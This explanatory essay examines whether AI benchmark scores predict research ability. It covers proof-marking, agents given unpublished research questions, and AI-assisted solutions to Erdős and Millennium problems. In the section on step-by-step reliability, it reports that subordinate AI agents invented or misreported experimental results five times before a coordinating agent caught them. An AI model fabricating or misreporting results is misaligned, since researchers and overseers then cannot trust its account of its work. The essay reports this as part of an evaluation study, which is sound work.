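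A language model also marks the proofs. It compares each one with the published proof four times and accepts it if at least three verdicts are favourable. It agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on 100 proofs, although the researchers seem to have used the same 100 to tune its instructions. If it rejected one correct proof in ten, a perfect solver would score 90%. Marking errors may therefore account for part of the gap between the best score, 71%, and 100%, all of which Paparas and colleagues treat as room for improvement.

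The 71% came from Colosseum, Google's harness, which produced two proofs of each statement with different models and chose one by having the second model criticise the first model's proof. It used a different model as critic because models judged their own work poorly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93% of the time, so they gave little warning of a mistake. A mathematician working alone has to catch her own mistakes, and a score for proofs that someone else marks doesn't measure that ability.

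All 300 statements in TCS-Bench are true. Paparas and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a test built by altering true statements to make them false. Leading models tried to prove the false statements between 29% and 70% of the time. A model that does this could score well on TCS-Bench and still spend months trying to prove a false conjecture.

### When two measures disagree

No large study has compared models' exam scores with their success at research. The closest substitute is to compare the same models' results on several tests. The table below combines OpenAI's figures with the number of problems each model solved in the FrontierMath Erdős run, a test on 68 unsolved problems.

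| Model | HLE, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science | Erdős problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 97.6% | 64.6% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 87.8% | 52.6% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% | 87.8% | 21.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 83.0% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 73.2% | 30.0% | not tested |

Astra was the only model in the run to solve an Erdős problem, but it has the lowest HLE score of the four models with HLE scores. Fable 5.1 has the highest, nearly 8 points above Astra's, so HLE scores did not predict which model would solve a problem in this run.

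But the difference between two solved problems out of 68 and none is too small to show that Astra is better. If the two models were equally good and the two successes were split between them at random, Astra would get both one time in four. The disagreement is also partly due to subject matter. HLE covers everything from classics to chemistry, so there is little reason to expect it to predict which model is best at Erdős problems. Tier 4, which is all mathematics, ranks Astra first.

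Tier 4 is worse at showing how well a model with a given score will do on research problems. Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved 3% of the 68 Erdős problems with one attempt at each, and models that scored between about 75% and 88% solved none. Because Tier 4 is now saturated, a model that solved ten of the Erdős problems could score at most about two points higher than Astra.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are level on Tier 4 and about a point apart on HLE, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks that a model carries out on a computer, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% and Fable 5 scores 21.4%. Someone judging by either HLE or Tier 4 would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to a scientist.

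Across the four models with both scores, the rank correlation between HLE and Terminal-Bench Science is −0.4. With only four models, chance alone would give −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time, so this doesn't show that better exam results go with worse scientific work. OpenAI chose the tests, and a different selection might have put the models in a different order.

### Giving agents an unpublished research question

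The tests so far have all used tasks that a program or a marking scheme can score. Real research has no such scoring method, and peer review, the usual substitute, is unreliable. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective. If half of the variation in an outcome is noise, even a perfect predictor of quality would correlate with it at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Companies can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

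*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses another approach, called shadow evaluation. The team gave an AI agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, then had researchers who wrote the submission review the agent's result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

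They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a type of model that works on tables expects. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in an open-source harness, had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, extra money for experiments, and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all of the colleagues Kirgis and coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were sensible and close to their own first ideas.

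They still rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the tests failed. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other, it tried six approaches in 14 hours, gave up on all of them, and argued that no such detector could exist, an inference the reviewer called "a huge leap".

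The agents also made poor use of good advice. A second AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An exam wouldn't reveal any of this, because a solver doesn't have to decide that the last two days' work was a mistake.

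Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and 83.0% on Tier 4. It found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but again ran experiments too small to answer the question and contributed nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail, because a system that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts one time in four. The rejections are also no evidence about whether exam scores predict research performance, because finding a correlation requires some models to succeed and others to fail. The records of what the agents did are more useful, since the same faults appeared in both projects and with a second model.

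The reviewers were not neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it. The original study took months and used far more computing, so a good doctoral student might also have failed, though the student probably wouldn't have left half the budget unspent, as the AI did.

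Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test the strongest models, partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Astra came out after the study. Its score on Terminal-Bench Science is nearly three times Sol's, but those tasks don't require a model to abandon a bad plan and start again, so it is hard to know whether Astra would have done better in the study.

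### Being right every time

Research also takes many steps, whereas an exam score is an average over separate questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested how consistently models get easy things right. It used 544 prompts, in families of four close variants, that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

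The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt. But on average, they answered all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts for only 85.8% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model could solve every family at least some of the time.

For work in which each step depends on the last, small failure rates add up. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of finishing *n* steps is

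$$P = p^n$$

At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right is 22% for 50 steps and 5% for 100. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, a model would need 99.9% accuracy per step. The difference between 97% and 99.9% looks small on an exam and would be hard to detect on a set of 198 questions like GPQA Diamond, but it would make a model far more likely to complete a long project.

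The formula underestimates the success of models that make the same mistakes repeatedly. Each family has 16 answers, from four attempts at each of four prompts. If a model got each answer right independently 97% of the time, it would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The actual figure is 85.8% because the failures cluster on particular prompts. A user who knew which prompts these were could avoid them. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a project with no pictures might have far fewer errors.

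Kelly and colleagues also selected the prompts for difficulty. They developed each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. As with HLE, this lowers the scores, especially for the five models used for filtering.

If a model that gets 97% of steps right caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake would rise from 5% to 74%. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did some of this checking. A coordinating agent split the work among subordinate agents, which invented or misreported results five times, and it caught all five. The researchers found no false results in the final papers, but reviewers rejected the papers because the agents had run the wrong experiments.

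## What AI solutions to open problems show

In the same year that reviewers rejected the papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, other AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Companies and hobbyists produced these solutions outside any benchmark, with no fixed budget or agreed list of problems. For each result, readers therefore have to ask whether the answer was new, who chose the problem, how many attempts failed, what people contributed and who checked the work, all of which a benchmark would have recorded.

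### Problems that already had answers

On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333, on sums of sets of whole numbers, to Thomas Bloom's website. Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, and Barreto believed this was the first one that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto said he had made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

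Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, so it's easy to miss an existing answer to one of his problems. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team reported answers to 13 of them, but nine were old solutions that people had forgotten. Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians, but it shows skill at searching rather than at solving open problems. After a second review of an early version of its collection, *OpenFrontiers* removed two problems from the solved list, one because its answer was already in the literature and the other because someone had refuted the claimed solution.

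Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it by 4 January, and nobody has found an earlier solution. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Price gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had an answer that looked workable. Barreto then used another AI tool, Aristotle, to confirm the logic. None of these steps supplied a mathematical idea, and Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions himself.

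A new result can also be minor. When Epoch AI first ran GPT-5.4 Pro on its own collection of unsolved problems, the model solved none. It made some novel observations about one problem, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting.

### The unit distance conjecture

The problem that an internal OpenAI model settled in May 2026 is widely considered important. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he later offered $500 for resolving his conjecture about it. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems a month before OpenAI's announcement, so he didn't call it important merely because an AI had solved it.

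A square grid can give many pairs of points at distance one. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers can be written as such a sum in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances equal to one. Erdős used numbers with more such sums as the grid grew, and got about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, for some constant *C*. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra part of the exponent would do so for every arrangement.

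The model found arrangements in which it doesn't shrink. Grid points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems from algebraic number theory, and turned each one into a set of points in the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. If *f* measures the size of the number system, the set has at most *A<sup>f</sup>* points and at least ½*B<sup>f</sup>* pairs one unit apart, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is the larger. It follows that

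$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}B^f \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{points})^{\log B/\log A}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 and stays the same as *f* grows, which disproves the conjecture. The model's own proof gave no explicit value for the exponent. In the simplified version it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, and OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since raised it to 1.014.

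Most of the human work came after the model found the proof. OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the mathematics of this proof in one shot. People then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it. The model had balanced several primes against one another, and Sawin saw that one was enough.

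Computers have also checked the 18-page argument. The full Lean version has 1.2 million lines. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, presents a 14,831-line version that accepts two earlier results without proof. The difference in length suggests that nearly all of the full version is established mathematics and that the model's own contribution is fairly short.

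### How surprising the ideas were

Timothy Gowers, one of Alon's co-authors, first heard about the result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, and was relieved. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

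To make this more precise, he describes an informal measure of difficulty that his research group has discussed. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible series. Each further bit doubles the search.

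The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This would provide one bit of information if a proof and a disproof seemed equally likely, but Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. For an expert who gave a disproof a 5% chance, the hint would provide more than four bits. Gowers thinks it is then natural to try to generalise Erdős's grid to other number systems. Sawin suggested another hint that would have helped substantially, to use a sequence of systems of increasing size. The whole series of hints seems fairly short to Gowers, who suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer one.

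Bloom gives a similar explanation for why people missed the construction. To find it, someone had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory well. Few people met all these conditions, but the model did. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

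Other mathematicians rate the ideas more highly. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out. Bloom's answer to whether mathematicians learned something new about the problem is "a moderated yes". They learned that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected, but they gained no powerful new geometric tools. Within weeks, he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. This later result is better evidence of the ideas' value than praise on the day of the announcement, because it shows that other people could use them.

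### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

*OpenFrontiers* gives some idea of how often AI now contributes. The published solutions to 55 of its 110 problems solved in 2026 credit an AI system with the key mathematics. OpenAI's models get credit for 46, Anthropic's for five, Google's for four and Harmonic's for three, with some problems counted more than once. For another 36, the solvers disclosed AI assistance but credited people with the solution, and for the remaining 19 they disclosed no use of AI. The share credited to AI rose from 14 of 34 problems in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 between July and September.

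This doesn't mean that AI was responsible for half of all open problems solved in 2026. The curators found some of the problems in public releases of AI-produced solutions, which exclude problems solved by people alone. They also needed a Lean statement for every problem, which favours areas of mathematics where people and models already use Lean. A different search could have produced a much higher or lower share.

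Nor does the count show how often a model succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. If a model has probability *p* of solving any one problem, independently of the others, its chance of solving at least one of *N* problems is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model solves 1% of the problems it tries, a company that runs it on 300 problems has a 95% chance of having at least one solution to announce. A company whose model solves half of them will certainly have one too, so readers can infer very little about a model's success rate from one announced solution.

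Some teams have published how many problems they tried:

| Effort | Problems tried | New solutions | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind team, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, unit distance, May 2026 | not disclosed | at least 1 | unknown |

The May team's share is close to the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored on FrontierMath Erdős, though Bloom chose those problems for their difficulty, while the DeepMind team took problems that people had already written in formal logic. The rise from 0.6% to 2.5% may reflect this choice of problems as well as better models. The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that figure applies to every problem it tried, then at $300 each the whole effort cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

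OpenAI didn't say how many problems were in its collection when it announced the unit distance result. If the model solved only that problem, its success rate was 10% for a collection of ten and less than 0.2% for all 650 or so open Erdős problems. OpenAI did measure how often its models could solve the unit distance problem again with different amounts of computing. That indicates whether the first success was a fluke, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the result can't be used to estimate the success rate on the others.

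Hobbyists' failures are even harder to count. Bloom was surprised by how many of the early solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, and nobody knows how many others tried the same problems and gave up.

### Navier–Stokes and the rumour that started it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down.

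OpenAI chose the problem after hearing on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It ran its new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. According to passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents had their answer after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars".

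The number of problems tried is better known here than for the unit distance problem. Six Millennium problems were open, so OpenAI had solved one of at least six within a week. That is a striking rate for problems this hard, though a laboratory with an ordinary budget couldn't expect to match it.

But OpenAI already had a reason to think that problems like Navier–Stokes were within reach. It had heard rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. The rumours exaggerated what they had done. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, they had shown that a fluid without viscosity can break down when an outside force pushes on it, which is a step towards solving Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI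 solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem solved.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts he and Alpöge had entered into Codex. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication and that the two proofs differ significantly. It added, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. An unsolved problem gives less protection against contamination when the people closest to a solution enter their drafts into products of the company whose model later solves it.

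Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have so far learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

The Lean proof doesn't entirely settle whether the manuscript's argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match that argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified only one of them, and mathematicians still have to check the one in the manuscript, which they have been struggling to read.

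### Proofs that nobody has read in full

OpenAI's next Millennium result was harder for outsiders to examine. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem has two parts, proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had written the proof by 9 September and that the company had waited for the Lean version, which took until 16 October. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page text private while five physicists assessed it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called on the company to publish the details at once.

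Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, proves the right statement. They released the code but not the text, which they do not claim to understand fully. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work using an approach that a person had already found.

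Ten days later, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number strays as little as possible from the standard estimate. Many published results assume it.

People contributed more here than to the unit distance proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then got ahead of him and supplied key steps. He admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them may make no sense. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work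 with AI produced over 250,000 pages. He hasn't said how many were dead ends.

The checking was unusually thorough for a proof that no person can read. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, and on 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the statement is identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. This removes most of the usual worry about formal statements, because Alpöge and Claude didn't write the definition they had to satisfy. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that in his own check all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.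 Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

An explanation will take longer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. Lean can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but until someone completes an explanation, nobody can say how many hints an expert would have needed, or whether the key steps were new ideas or a huge amount of routine calculation.

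Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page Navier–Stokes paper the same day, claiming that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had yet checked the claim.

### Ability in general or ability at checkable problems

The unit distance result alone shows that language models can do more than repeat or slightly vary what they have read. A model disproved a conjecture that, in Alon's words, "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed" to settle. Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Unreported failures don't weaken this conclusion, because a model that fails on 99 problems and solves the hundredth has still produced a new result.

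How far this ability extends is less clear. People chose every problem described above and stated it precisely before the model began. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. Of the 12,151 problem records that *OpenFrontiers* gathered from ten fields, 93% are in mathematics, and only 16% have a Lean statement. A cautious reading of these results is that models can solve problems with short statements and checkable answers, which is a small part of what researchers do.

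This caution is reasonable, but people have mostly tried models on problems whose answers they could check, so successes would be concentrated there even if models were equally good at other research. That concentration is therefore only weak evidence that models are worse at other research. Tasks like the ones Kirgis and colleagues set provide better evidence, because the agents had to decide which experiments were worth running and chose badly.

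The range of open problems AI can solve has also grown quickly. In May, Gowers could take some comfort that the model had found a counterexample instead of a proof, though he expected later solutions to be harder to explain away. By the end of November, Lean had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yang–Mills existence doesn't have a particularly short statement either, since physicists had to confirm that the formal version captured the problem's meaning. In both cases, however, a person supplied much of the direction. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".
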